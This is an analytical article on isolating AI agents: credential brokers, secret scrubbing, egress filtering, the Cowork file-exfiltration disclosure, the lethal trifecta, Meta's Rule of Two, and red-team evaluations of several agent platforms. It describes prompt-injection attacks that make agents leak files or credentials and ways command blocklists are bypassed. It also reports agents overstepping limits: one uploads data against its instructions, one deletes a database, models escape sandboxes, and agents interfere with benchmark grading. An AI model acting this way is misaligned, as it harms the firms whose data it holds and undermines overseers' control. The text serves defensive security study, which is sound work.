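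The draft treats bypassing the broker as a serious threat. It recommends blocking the agent's direct connections to services that use a proxy, because a compromised agent won't follow the rules. It also separates the component that approves requests from the one that handles credentials. If either component fails, or if the credential store or audit log fails, the broker issues nothing, which is safe but stops the agent's work.

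All these designs collect secrets in one place, where a single break-in can expose many of them. In March 2026, according to Hartman, attackers planted a credential stealer in LiteLLM, a gateway that holds companies' keys for dozens of AI providers. GitGuardian found a flaw in Smithery, a popular registry of MCP servers, that exposed a token. The token gave control over more than 3,000 hosted servers and access to the keys of thousands of customers. A firm that adopts a broker assumes it can protect one small program better than it can protect many agents. That seems reasonable if the program stays small and runs no code the agents wrote.

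### A vault tested by its maker

Kenney and colleagues, who all work for Corvic, tested the company's product Corvic Security Vault on 27 September 2026. Code running in the product's sandbox chooses a connector by name, and the vault adds the credential to requests to that connector's own web address.

The team ran 16 probes from inside the sandbox and wrote down the expected result of each in advance. They searched environment variables, request headers and the usual locations of credential files. They sent requests to unrelated services and to three sites that send back whatever they receive, to see whether the vault would attach a key. They also tried the internal addresses from which cloud machines can obtain credentials.

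All 16 probes gave the expected result. One of them, a GitHub request that had to succeed with the vault's credential, was an important control because a sandbox with no network connection could have passed most of the others.

A second connector, for a service that publishes economic data, failed because the vault put the key in a header and the service required it in the web address. The mistake disclosed nothing, but it shows that storing keys centrally doesn't guarantee correct settings.

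These results cover one product in one configuration. Kenney and colleagues describe their sample as small and chosen for the purpose, and they did not test redirects, login renewal, browser tools or an approved service that had become malicious. They also did not check how the vault encrypts its contents or separates customers. They suggest that the most valuable next step is to run an established prompt-injection benchmark against the vault, since they looked for keys and did not measure what a hijacked model could do with the connectors.

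### Secrets that arrive as data

A proxy could not have prevented Microsoft's other credential incident, in which the agent saved a customer's secret to memory, because the secret was in code that the agent was supposed to read. The agent also quoted the secret in its findings, and it spread to sub-agents and investigation notes.

A proxy protects the credentials that an agent uses to log in, but a legitimate request can also return secrets, for example when a command retrieves a database's connection details. Once secrets enter the context, they can remain stored for a long time. Microsoft, for example, keeps the agent's conversations, which may include excerpts from results, until someone deletes them.

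Microsoft is piloting output scrubbing, in which software inspects the result of each tool call and removes secrets before the model reads it. The software can search for the exact values of known secrets or for patterns typical of secrets, such as the fixed prefixes of many API keys.

Searching for known values works for the firm's own keys, but it won't find a customer's forgotten password, because that won't be on the list. Even a known value can appear in several forms, so a scrubber that looked only for the plain form would miss encoded copies. *Tracekit Box*, which checks outgoing traffic, looks for each secret in its plain form and in four common encodings.

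A scrubber can find unfamiliar secrets by their appearance, but many have no distinctive format. In 2025, detectors built for a particular service identified 55.4% of the secrets GitGuardian found. It had to recognize the rest by their randomness and surroundings, which is much less certain. A strict scrubber would also remove harmless strings that resemble keys, such as file checksums, which the agent may need.

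*Soei* used a filter to remove secrets before saving the developer's history. A later search of that history found none, but it could detect only strings that looked like credentials, so other secrets may have remained. The filter also ran too late to keep the original secrets from the model.

A firm should therefore replace any credential an agent has seen, whether or not a scrubber caught it. Many organizations are slow to do this. Over 64% of the secrets that GitGuardian found and confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

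### What can a hijacked agent still do?

A hijacked agent can still take any action the proxy allows. Hostile text in a supplier's PDF could lead the invoice assistant to send a request to delete a purchase order. If the proxy permits deletions, it will add the real credential to that request.

Kenney and colleagues rate the risk of a user pasting a secret into a prompt at 25 out of 25 without a vault and 4 with one. For a connector with too many permissions, a vault lowers the score only from 20 to 15. These scores are the team's judgments, not measurements, but the contrast is sound because moving a key to a vault doesn't change what the key can do.

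Stronger cryptography has the same limit. In Ganesan's proposed design, private keys never leave secure hardware, and the harness, not the model, determines which service each signature is for. If hostile text leads the agent to an attacker's server, the agent has no credential that works there. Ganesan accepts that the text can still make the agent misuse any service the user has approved.

*SUDP* (2026) limits the permission to a single operation. The agent prepares a request with a reference in place of the secret, and the user sees the full operation before approving it. Trusted software then carries out exactly that request. This prevents an agent from getting approval for one action and performing another. However, it relies on the user to notice a bad request, and users become less attentive as requests multiply, so it suits a few large payments better than every database lookup.

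Keeping the invoice assistant's bank and database keys in a broker outside the sandbox closes all four routes to the stored credentials, provided the bank add-on cannot run code inside the broker. The routes to payments stay open, but the payment tool's list of approved payees and its cap on the amount limit them. The broker should enforce both limits before it uses the bank's key.

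## Why can data still leave through an approved destination?

A broker can keep the bank's key away from the invoice assistant, but the firm's contracts and payroll files are worth stealing too. If hostile text gets the assistant to open one of them, the firm can then only try to stop the contents from leaving. Egress control does this by enforcing rules, outside the agent, about what data may be sent to which network destinations.

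The safest general policy is an allowlist, which blocks all outgoing traffic except to named destinations. An administrator can write this list once for an ordinary web application, which contacts the same few servers every day, but an agent's destinations depend on the task. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar warns that a tight list stops an agent from doing research or calling new services, and that someone has to update the list for every new integration.

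Many products therefore start with an open network. Vercel Sandbox, a service that runs code in microVMs, allows all network access until the customer sets a policy, according to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*. Claude Code's sandbox blocks network access by default. Microsoft's engineers describe the Azure SRE Agent's outgoing traffic as blocked by default, but Microsoft's customer documentation, *Azure SRE Agent network integration (preview)*, lists the unrestricted mode as the default and recommends a stricter one for production.

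The rules also have to run where the agent's code can't change them. In *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, Tuttle (2026) explains that Vercel's firewall runs on the host, outside the microVM. The host redirects the sandbox's connections through the firewall, so a program can't bypass the firewall by ignoring proxy settings. An operator can also tighten the policy during a run, for example by allowing package downloads during set-up and blocking them before untrusted code starts.

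### What can a network filter read?

Filters work at three levels, and each level reveals more about the traffic:

| Level | What the filter reads | What it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Address | The server's numeric address | Different sites at the same address |
| Domain name | The host name that a program announces when it opens an encrypted connection | Different accounts and functions on the same site |
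| Full request | The path, the type of request, the headers and the content | A proper and an improper use of the same permitted request |

Address rules work with any kind of traffic and suit fixed or private networks, but they work poorly for large public services. Microsoft gives the example of GitHub and the main package registries, whose addresses change so often that an outdated list breaks the agent. It offers switches that send this traffic around the customer's firewall, but describes them as a temporary measure until the customer can filter by host name.

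A firewall can filter by domain name without decrypting traffic, because the host name is sent unencrypted at the start of the connection. But many sites share servers, so a connection approved for one site can sometimes reach another. Vercel says many providers reject such requests, but its own firewall doesn't prevent them by default. Vercel recommends approving specific host names whose servers host no other sites.

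Domain name lookups can also carry data out, because they travel to outside servers. Vercel's strictest mode blocks lookups as well. A policy that lists only permitted addresses leaves lookups unrestricted, even if all those addresses are private. Tuttle mentions similar gaps from recent research, including an empty allowlist that permitted everything.

The filter has to decrypt a request to check all of it. Normally, a program encrypts its traffic so that only the destination can read it, and checks a certificate to confirm the destination's identity. A decrypting filter presents its own certificate instead, so every program in the sandbox has to trust the filter's certificate authority. Vercel creates a separate authority for each sandbox, discards it when the sandbox stops, and decrypts only the domains whose rules require it.

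Like a credential proxy, the filter can then read everything the agent exchanges with those domains, and so can an intruder who takes it over. Programs that keep their own list of trusted certificate authorities fail until someone adds the new one. The method also doesn't work for some traffic. For example, Vercel can filter connections to Postgres databases by domain but cannot add credentials to them. McKerchar also finds decryption costly and network controls hard to debug when they fail.

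Rules on full requests are also easy to get wrong. In Vercel's system, when a rule adds a credential to one kind of request, other kinds still go through without it unless the customer adds a final rule that rejects them.

### The Cowork disclosure

In January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor found a way to get private files out of Claude Cowork (Willison, 2026, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*). Cowork allowed outgoing web traffic only to a list of approved domains. The list included Anthropic's own API, which programs use to access the company's models, because Cowork can't work without it.

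The attack began with a file in the user's workspace that contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and used the key to upload them to Anthropic's file service. The filter allowed the upload because the destination was on its approved list, and the files went to the attacker's account. According to The Decoder, no step required a person's approval.

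The attacker supplied a credential instead of stealing one, so hiding the user's keys behind a credential proxy would not have helped unless the proxy also rejected keys from elsewhere.

An agent that can contact a domain can use every function the domain offers. For this reason Anthropic, which had thought of its list of approved domains as a filter on destinations, now suggests treating each entry as a grant of capabilities. Permission to contact Anthropic's API included permission to upload files to any customer's account. Similarly, the firm has to allow the supplier's portal so that the invoice assistant can look up orders, but if the portal has a message form, the assistant can also send the payroll file to the supplier, who may have written the hostile PDF.

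Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy that decrypts traffic to its API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the token issued to that session of the virtual machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material.

This proxy runs inside the virtual machine, which seems to break the rule about enforcing limits outside the sandbox. Anthropic says it put the proxy there because a request's origin can be identified only inside the virtual machine. On Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer's program. But a proxy inside the virtual machine is more exposed to hostile code than one on the host. Anthropic says that only two of the six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's original design would still work if an attacker took full control of the virtual machine.

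The fix also covers only one service. Any other approved site where strangers can open accounts has the same weakness, and an agent often needs several such sites. Microsoft notes that a thief would often send stolen credentials to the same places the agent has to reach, such as GitHub. An operator can narrow some of these permissions, but someone has to do this separately for each service. For instance, the operator can allow one storage folder instead of a whole cloud provider, or apply rules to individual web requests, as ceLLMate does for browser agents.

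Approved servers can also pass data on to unapproved ones. In October 2026, the security start-up AIR reported a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filtering that could let an agent's data reach an unapproved server even though the sandbox contacted only approved ones. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, according to AIR, Vercel needed time to find a patch because it was unclear how to make one. Vercel did not immediately respond to a request for comment. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out.

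### Judging intent or limiting reach

Developers can't reliably catch improper uploads by checking whether the agent is doing what its user wants, and two other incidents show why.

Microsoft's SRE Agent uploaded a test screenshot to a public text-recognition service to finish its task. A customer's screenshot could have ended up in an unknown company's logs in the same way. The agent's instructions prohibited sending such data out, but the network allowed the upload.

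A check for malicious intent would have found none. A domain allowlist would have blocked the upload because nobody had approved the service. The agent would then have failed to read the screenshot, so a complete solution also needs an approved tool for reading images. Without one, the agent has a reason to keep looking for another way to send the screenshot out.

The second is Anthropic's phishing exercise, in which Claude Code sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the employee, so the agent's actions would have passed a check that compares them with the user's request.

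The three incidents call for different limits:

| Incident | Where the idea of sending data came from | Would a domain allowlist have stopped it? | What else would have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowork disclosure | Hidden text in a file | No, because the service was on the list | Checking whose account the request used |
| SRE Agent's screenshot | The agent itself | Yes | An approved tool for reading images |
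| Phishing exercise | The user's own prompt | Yes, unless the list included the attacker's address | Keeping the credentials file out of reach |

Anthropic says that in both the Cowork disclosure and the phishing exercise, defences in the model had nothing unusual to detect. This is more convincing for the exercise than for the Cowork attack, where the instructions came from a file. Defences against prompt injection normally check files, and a more resistant model might have ignored the instructions. Still, limiting what the agent can reach works whether the model is fooled, mistaken or obedient.

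A limit on destinations cannot determine whether a particular transfer is appropriate. The same rule that lets the assistant send an invoice query to the portal also lets it send a contract. Monitoring can cover part of this gap. McKerchar recommends checking outgoing traffic for known secret formats and unusually large uploads, starting with a period of logging only to learn what is normal. But monitoring alone detects a theft too late, and without decryption it can measure an upload's size but not inspect its contents.

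### Email, chat and tickets

A sandbox's network rules apply only to traffic that leaves the sandbox, and many of an agent's tools send data by another route. When the invoice assistant sends an email, the harness may pass the text to the firm's mail provider from outside the sandbox, and the provider will deliver it to any address. The firewall records, at most, a connection to an approved mail server. Chat messages, calendar invitations and support tickets can carry data out the same way.

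Willison (2025) calls the possible ways for data to leave "almost limitless" in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Data can leave through any tool that can make a web request, load an image or offer the user a link to click.

Even if a company routes its agent's traffic through its own firewall, the firewall may not filter traffic from these tools. Microsoft's SRE Agent uses connectors to link to other services. In the preview version of Microsoft's network integration, connector traffic goes over the public internet instead of through the customer's network, so the customer's firewall rules don't apply to it.

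The limits have to go into the tools. The invoice assistant's email tool could send only to colleagues and to the address on file for each supplier. This stops mail to strangers, but a dishonest supplier could still receive data because its address is approved. A stricter tool would accept only an invoice number and a choice of standard question, and write the message itself. This would prevent the assistant from putting a contract into an email, but also from answering a supplier's unexpected question.

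Another option is to require approval before each message. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) considers an agent that summarizes customer cases and drafts replies. Approval can control which replies are sent, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and may be able to disclose them through another permitted path. OpenAI therefore advises limiting both what an agent can read and what it can send. It adds that connecting a tool doesn't authorize an agent to use everything the tool can do, which is similar to what Anthropic learned about domains.

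Shared tools also expose agents to hostile text. After the phishing exercise, Anthropic's staff posted the working prompt in the company's internal chat to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat, so the staff added a unique marker to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt.

Egress control doesn't close any of the sixteen routes through the invoice assistant, because hostile text can still lead the assistant to read a file or use a logged-in account. Egress control does reduce what an attacker gains from the routes that remain open.

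### The lethal trifecta

If any single outlet can leak data, an alternative is to make sure that an agent with private data never reads hostile text, or that an agent which reads hostile text has nothing private to send. Willison's "lethal trifecta" names the three capabilities that are dangerous in combination:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside

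An agent that can read untrusted content, access private data and send data out can follow an attacker's instructions to leak that data. Removing any one of these capabilities prevents the attack. Willison's advice is aimed especially at people who combine tools from different sources, which MCP encourages. A vendor can fix a leak in its own product, but no vendor controls which tools a user combines. A single tool can also provide all three capabilities. For example, GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues that anyone could write, access private projects and publish changes.

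A user can apply the rule by listing the agent's tools, without estimating how likely the model is to follow injected instructions. But the rule covers only data theft, so it does not address an agent that deletes the firm's ledger because of instructions in a PDF.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to other kinds of harm. It is named after Chromium's older *The Rule Of 2*, which allows code in Google's browser project to combine at most two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Browser developers can often satisfy that rule by choosing a safer language, but agent developers have no equivalent choice because no available model reliably separates instructions from data. They have to give up a useful capability instead.

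Meta's version says that within one session an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run unsupervised. A person has to approve its actions, or some other reliable check has to validate them. Meta gives a hypothetical example of each permitted pair:

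| Pair | Example | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A public travel assistant that knows the user's details | Booking or paying without confirmation, and opening web addresses it composed itself |
| A and C | A research assistant that browses the web and fills in forms | The user's logged-in sessions and most private information |
| B and C | A coding agent that can change internal systems | Any material that doesn't come from a trusted author |

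An agent can also switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. It might first browse the internet without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connections before it opens internal files. Any hostile text it read stays in its context after the switch and can still distort its answer. That text may also get into memory, and a later session that loads the memory has property A again even if it never opens a web page.

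Willison (2025) welcomed the rule in *New prompt injection papers* but objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe". An agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, not just private data, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter, for instance inside a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

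Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but the developer must still decide which systems are sensitive. A hijacked agent could fill even a public comment page, which may seem harmless, with fraudulent links under the company's name.

The rule also doesn't cover harm that happens without an attacker, as Meta acknowledges. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed only B and C, which the rule permits. Microsoft's agent uploaded its screenshot without any hostile instruction.

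The most common objection is that restrictions make agents less useful. McKerchar argues that people want the agents that read their data, understand outside material and act on it, and that trial projects fail when companies restrict their agents too much. Meta concedes that some popular uses don't fit the restrictions, such as background work where asking a person would be disruptive. Falling back on human approval also protects less than it seems to, since Claude Code's users approved about 93% of requests. Meta warns that a user may confirm a warning blindly.

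Willison nevertheless considers the Rule of Two the best practical advice while developers lack defences they can rely on. The same post describes tests in which researchers bypassed 12 published defences, most of them in more than 90% of attempts. Models have improved since then, but attacks that adapt to the model still succeed often enough that the rule's premise holds.

As described so far, the invoice assistant has all three properties. The firm could split the assistant's work into two sessions. The first would read the PDF and the supplier's portal, with no access to the firm's files or the payment tool. The second would receive only an invoice number and an amount from the first, then make the payment. Those two values still come from an untrusted document, so the second session partly has property A, and the payment tool's own checks have to catch a false amount. If hostile text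 hijacks the first session, that session can send the supplier only what it has read, which is the supplier's own invoice and orders.

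## Does isolation hold when it is tested?

Many of the results so far come from designers who tested their own defences, including those for IsolateGPT, ceLLMate and Corvic's vault, which all did well. Pirch and colleagues ran a harder test by attacking four agents that other people had built.

### Four agents, sixteen attacks

Each agent was the most popular GitHub project of its type in May 2026. OpenClaw has the most features and runs without a sandbox by default. IronClaw is a security-focused rewrite that runs many of its tools in WebAssembly. Nanobot has a small codebase, with a core loop of under 6,000 lines. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs an unmodified OpenClaw inside a container and adds limits on files and network traffic.

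Pirch and colleagues gave each agent its own virtual machine and restored a clean snapshot before every test, so one attack could not affect the next. A monitor in the machine's kernel checked for the event the attack was meant to cause, such as a write to a protected file. This is more reliable than reading the agent's replies, and it catches changes the agent later undoes. The team kept the default settings wherever possible, but turned on Nanobot's sandbox, as its documentation recommends. All four agents ran on Qwen3.5-122B, which anyone can download.

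The attackers had modest powers. They could send the agent messages or supply it with a malicious skill, and they knew its source code and default settings, but they had no direct access to the machine. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of up to three trials. The table shows how many of the applicable attacks succeeded:

| What the attacks tested | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot |
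|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface to tools | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation of users and skills | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Sandboxing | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Protection of logs | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| All attacks | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 |

Seven of the sixteen attacks succeeded against IronClaw, and seven succeeded against Nanobot. IronClaw's total is low partly because it has fewer features, so four of the attacks did not apply to it.

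### Why did sandboxes protect keys but not other users?

The attack on stored credentials worked only on OpenClaw. The other three agents ran in sandboxes that did not expose the credentials, so the model could not fetch them even if it complied with the attack. Across these three agents, only two of the 15 attacks on sandboxing succeeded. Pirch and colleagues attribute both to small mistakes. One let an attacker change IronClaw's configuration, and the other exposed NemoClaw's system prompt.

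Two attacks succeeded on all four agents: stealing another user's data and sending messages to people who had not contacted the agent. A sandbox blocks neither, because the agent can do both without leaving it. An agent that serves several users keeps their conversations and notes inside the sandbox, where it can read them. The agent also needs a messaging account to answer its users, and none of the four restricted that account to replies.

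NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside an outer sandbox, so comparing their results shows roughly what the sandbox adds. The sandbox stopped five attacks that had worked on OpenClaw without it. Four targeted the agent's program files, settings or secrets, and the fifth fetched an arbitrary web page. It stopped none of the five other attacks, which targeted the separation of users and skills. The comparison is not exact because the two agents used different messaging services.

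OpenClaw's documentation already tells operators with several users to separate sessions, so its developers could fairly object to the result on data theft. Pirch and colleagues argue that software should be secure by default because typical users don't know enough to choose stricter settings. A firm that shares one agent among its staff should change the defaults before it gives a second person access.

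### How much depends on the model?

Pirch and colleagues repeated the attacks on IronClaw and OpenClaw with other models. On IronClaw, six of the seven attacks that had succeeded before still worked with GPT-5.5, though the team had to reword some attacks for the newer models. In the seventh, an attempt to steal another user's secret, GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret but showed the attacker only a redacted version, so the model's behavior, rather than the agent's design, prevented the leak.

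On OpenClaw, Pirch and colleagues did not adapt the attacks, and the number that succeeded fell from 16 to 11 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, nine with Gemini 2.5 Flash and five with GPT-5.5. A better model stopped most of the attacks as written, so their conclusion that the choice of model makes little difference to a substantial part of the attacks seems too strong for OpenClaw. But a persistent attacker could probably succeed with more than five, because *BrowseSafe++* found that GPT-5.5 resisted fixed injections well but revised ones badly.

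The tests have other limits. Pirch and colleagues designed the attacks themselves and included only direct ones, not chains of several steps, so an agent that passed them all could still be insecure. They tested software from spring 2026 and reported the weaknesses to the developers, who may have fixed some since.

A larger test supports the same conclusion. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran 406 hostile tasks on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw, a variant of OpenClaw with added defences. They planted marked credentials and checked nine places where these might appear, including the agent's replies, outgoing messages, memory and logs. Between 20% and 70% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the platform and model.

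SeClaw, a hardened agent platform, cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 from 70% to 22%, partly by removing features that attackers could use. The rate against Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 22% on every platform, and SeClaw lowered it almost not at all. A resistant model and a hardened platform may therefore stop many of the same attacks, while about a fifth of attacks get past both. Hardening also made Gemini 3.1 Pro more vulnerable to some attacks.

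Malicious plugins succeeded every time on platforms without hardening, whichever model the agent used, because their code runs inside the agent's own process.

### Forbidden commands or limited reach?

Many users of coding agents rely on lists of forbidden commands. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) ran the test that Rashidi describes on 1,709 such lists, which developers had written for Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. Their software used a language model to suggest other commands with the effect that a list was meant to prevent, then ran each suggestion in a sandbox to confirm that it worked. They counted a list as fragile if it missed at least one command that worked. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the class considered.

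This is a strict standard, because the one missing command may be obscure. A fragile list can still prevent accidents, since an agent that isn't trying to get around it will probably use a common command. It is much weaker against an attacker, who can often read the list in the project's public files.

Writing the lists more carefully would not solve the problem. Chen and Lin found a gap even in a list that Anthropic maintains for Claude Code's auto mode. Completing a list for one class of operation took an average of 217 more entries. The people who wrote the lists had overlooked less familiar commands, and had apparently also left out versatile ones on purpose because agents need them for legitimate work. A complete list would therefore block more attacks, but also more of the user's tasks.

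To protect the payroll file with a list, the firm would have to foresee every command that could read it, including commands in software installed later. If the firm instead leaves the payroll folder out of the sandbox, none of those commands can read the file from inside it. A list may still help with files that the sandbox cannot hide because the agent needs them for its work. Chen and Lin tested only file operations on one Linux system, so their figures do not measure how well lists control network access.

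### Has anyone compared the designs?

There is little evidence about which defence a firm should buy first. Rashidi reviewed five papers on isolation designs and six on access control, and none of them compared its design with one of the other kind on a shared benchmark, so it is impossible to tell whether PORTICO's expiring permissions stop more attacks than IsolateGPT's separate processes, or how much better the two would work together.

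Rashidi also objects that these papers test defences against attacks their own authors built. One sandbox, for example, intercepted 100% of high-risk commands in its developer's tests. Rashidi contrasts these results with the failure rates of real command lists and suggests using the commands Chen and Lin discovered as a standard test for access-control systems.

That would be a useful test for any defence that reads commands, but less informative about a file boundary, which works the same however a command is worded. Rashidi's broader argument also rests on the absence of comparisons in 39 papers, and Rashidi acknowledges that the search was not exhaustive.

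Independent attackers test some products. In May 2026, the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin introduced a category for coding agents, with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as targets. Entries had to cross a security boundary during ordinary use, so manipulating the model's answers was not enough. According to Rashidi, contestants demonstrated flaws in all three, though the vendors already knew about some of them. The contest does not measure which design is hardest to break.

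Work published since Rashidi's review in July has only partly filled the gap. *Permission Denied* (2026) adds progressively stricter limits to an existing coding benchmark and measures how they affect an agent's success and costs. This helps a firm estimate these effects, but not how many attacks a restriction would prevent. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a survey from September, found a concrete evaluation of a defence in only seven of the 22 studies it reviewed. The benchmark by Niu and colleagues, which appeared shortly before Rashidi's review, compares whole platforms and cannot separate the effect of isolation from that of access control.

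*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) comes closest to the missing comparison. It addresses a weakness that many attacks on coding agents exploit. A check approves a name, such as a file path or symbolic link, but the computer then acts on whatever the name refers to. Commey built a broker that finds the actual file or program behind a name before deciding whether to allow the request. A sandbox forces all the agent's requests to go through the broker.

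Commey ran the same 74 attacks against several defences:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 74 |
| List of allowed tools and commands | 66 |
| The same list, with a sandbox around commands | 56 |
| Broker, without a sandbox around the agent | 12 |
| Broker, with a sandbox around the agent | 2 |

The results suggest that access control and isolation work best together. Without the sandbox, ten attacks succeeded by bypassing the broker. The ordinary command sandbox did poorly because it restricted only the commands the agent ran, and even those could read files anywhere on the machine. Replacing a list of forbidden commands with a list of allowed ones achieves little by itself, as the second row shows.

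The full design stopped 72 attacks, blocking 58 and holding 14 for a person to review. A careless reviewer could still let those 14 through. The two attacks that succeeded disguised a secret and sent it to an approved destination.

Ten of the 74 attacks reproduced publicly disclosed incidents, which makes them better evidence than attacks Commey invented. The list of allowed commands stopped none of these ten, and adding the command sandbox stopped four. The full design blocked seven and held the other three for review.

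This protection made the agent less useful. With the full design, the agent completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, with eight requests for approval, but only four of seven longer workflows. It completed everything in the three setups without the broker. One reason for the failures is that the design prevents programs from starting other programs, which many build tools need to do. Speed was a smaller problem, since the broker added about 4 milliseconds to a simple request.

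Commey's comparison covers one small project on macOS, uses scripted attacks, and tests imitations of existing agents' sandboxes instead of the real products. Rashidi's question therefore remains largely open until someone tests independently built isolation and access-control systems against the same attacks.

### Do standard components hold up better than custom ones?

The case for relying on isolation is that mature components still limit most of the harm when they are well configured and patched. Anthropic's account of its own products offers some support for this. It describes its hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor as dependable and says its custom proxy was the component that failed in the Cowork disclosure. Well-resourced attackers had been testing gVisor and seccomp long before agents existed, so Anthropic concentrated its reviews on the newer software around them.

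This is one company's account of its own experience, and it is not entirely reassuring. Anthropic also says that its models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, but it does not identify which component failed.

The Cowork disclosure is also weaker evidence against custom software than it first appears, because the proxy applied its list of approved domains as Anthropic intended. A widely used proxy with the same list would have allowed the same upload.

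*Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) distinguishes the mechanism that enforces a boundary from the policy that decides what lies inside it. It examines attacks in which coding agents interfere with a benchmark's grading, using only the access that the benchmark gives them. A microVM would enforce the same policy more reliably, but it would not stop any of these attacks.

Custom code also has ordinary bugs. While building and testing the broker, Commey found eight flaws in it, seven of them the kind it was supposed to prevent in other software. The three flaws that let Claude Code run a project's settings too early were also in custom code, written by Anthropic.

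Standard components have flaws too. Rashidi points to a 2024 vulnerability in runc, a program that many systems use to run containers, which let a specially made container reach the host's files. But many people look for flaws in standard components and every user can install the same fix, whereas a firm that wrote its own container software would have to find and repair the flaws itself. A firm that chooses a mature sandbox still has to keep it up to date.

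### Is a sandbox enough for highly capable models?

Highly capable models are harder to isolate because they may find flaws that an ordinary program would never look for. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI models under reduced safeguards got past isolation in internal evaluations that year and used credentials they could reach. OpenAI says it is responding with more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

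Rashidi also describes SandboxEscapeBench, a test in which capable models found and exploited weaknesses that researchers had deliberately put into containers. Neither case measures how often a released model, with its normal safeguards, would escape a patched and well-configured microVM. Results from older models may also soon be out of date. In Anthropic's experience, more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions.

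These escapes are a good reason not to rely on isolation alone, but the case for other defences would be strong even if no agent ever escaped. The data theft and unauthorized messages in the tests by Pirch and colleagues, like the Cowork upload, required no escape because the agent misused access it already had. Such misuse is the more pressing problem for a firm with an invoice assistant, since a thief who can get the assistant to pay a false invoice doesn't need to break out of its virtual machine. Escape is a much more serious concern for a company that tests how well new models can attack computers.

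Anthropic does not treat protections in the model as sufficient either. It wants defences in the model, the environment and the tools to overlap, so that one can limit the damage when another fails.

*Airlock* (2026) proposes a second boundary in case the first fails. It pairs the agent's virtual machine with another that handles all its network and storage traffic, and uses processor hardware to protect each machine. The second machine enforces the rules on files, network access and credentials, even if an attacker takes full control of the first. However, the design requires changes to processor firmware and to the kernels of both machines, which puts new custom code in the most trusted parts of the system. A firm could get some of the same benefit from standard components by running its credential broker and network filter on a different computer from the agent. An attacker who escaped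 the sandbox would then not immediately control either one.
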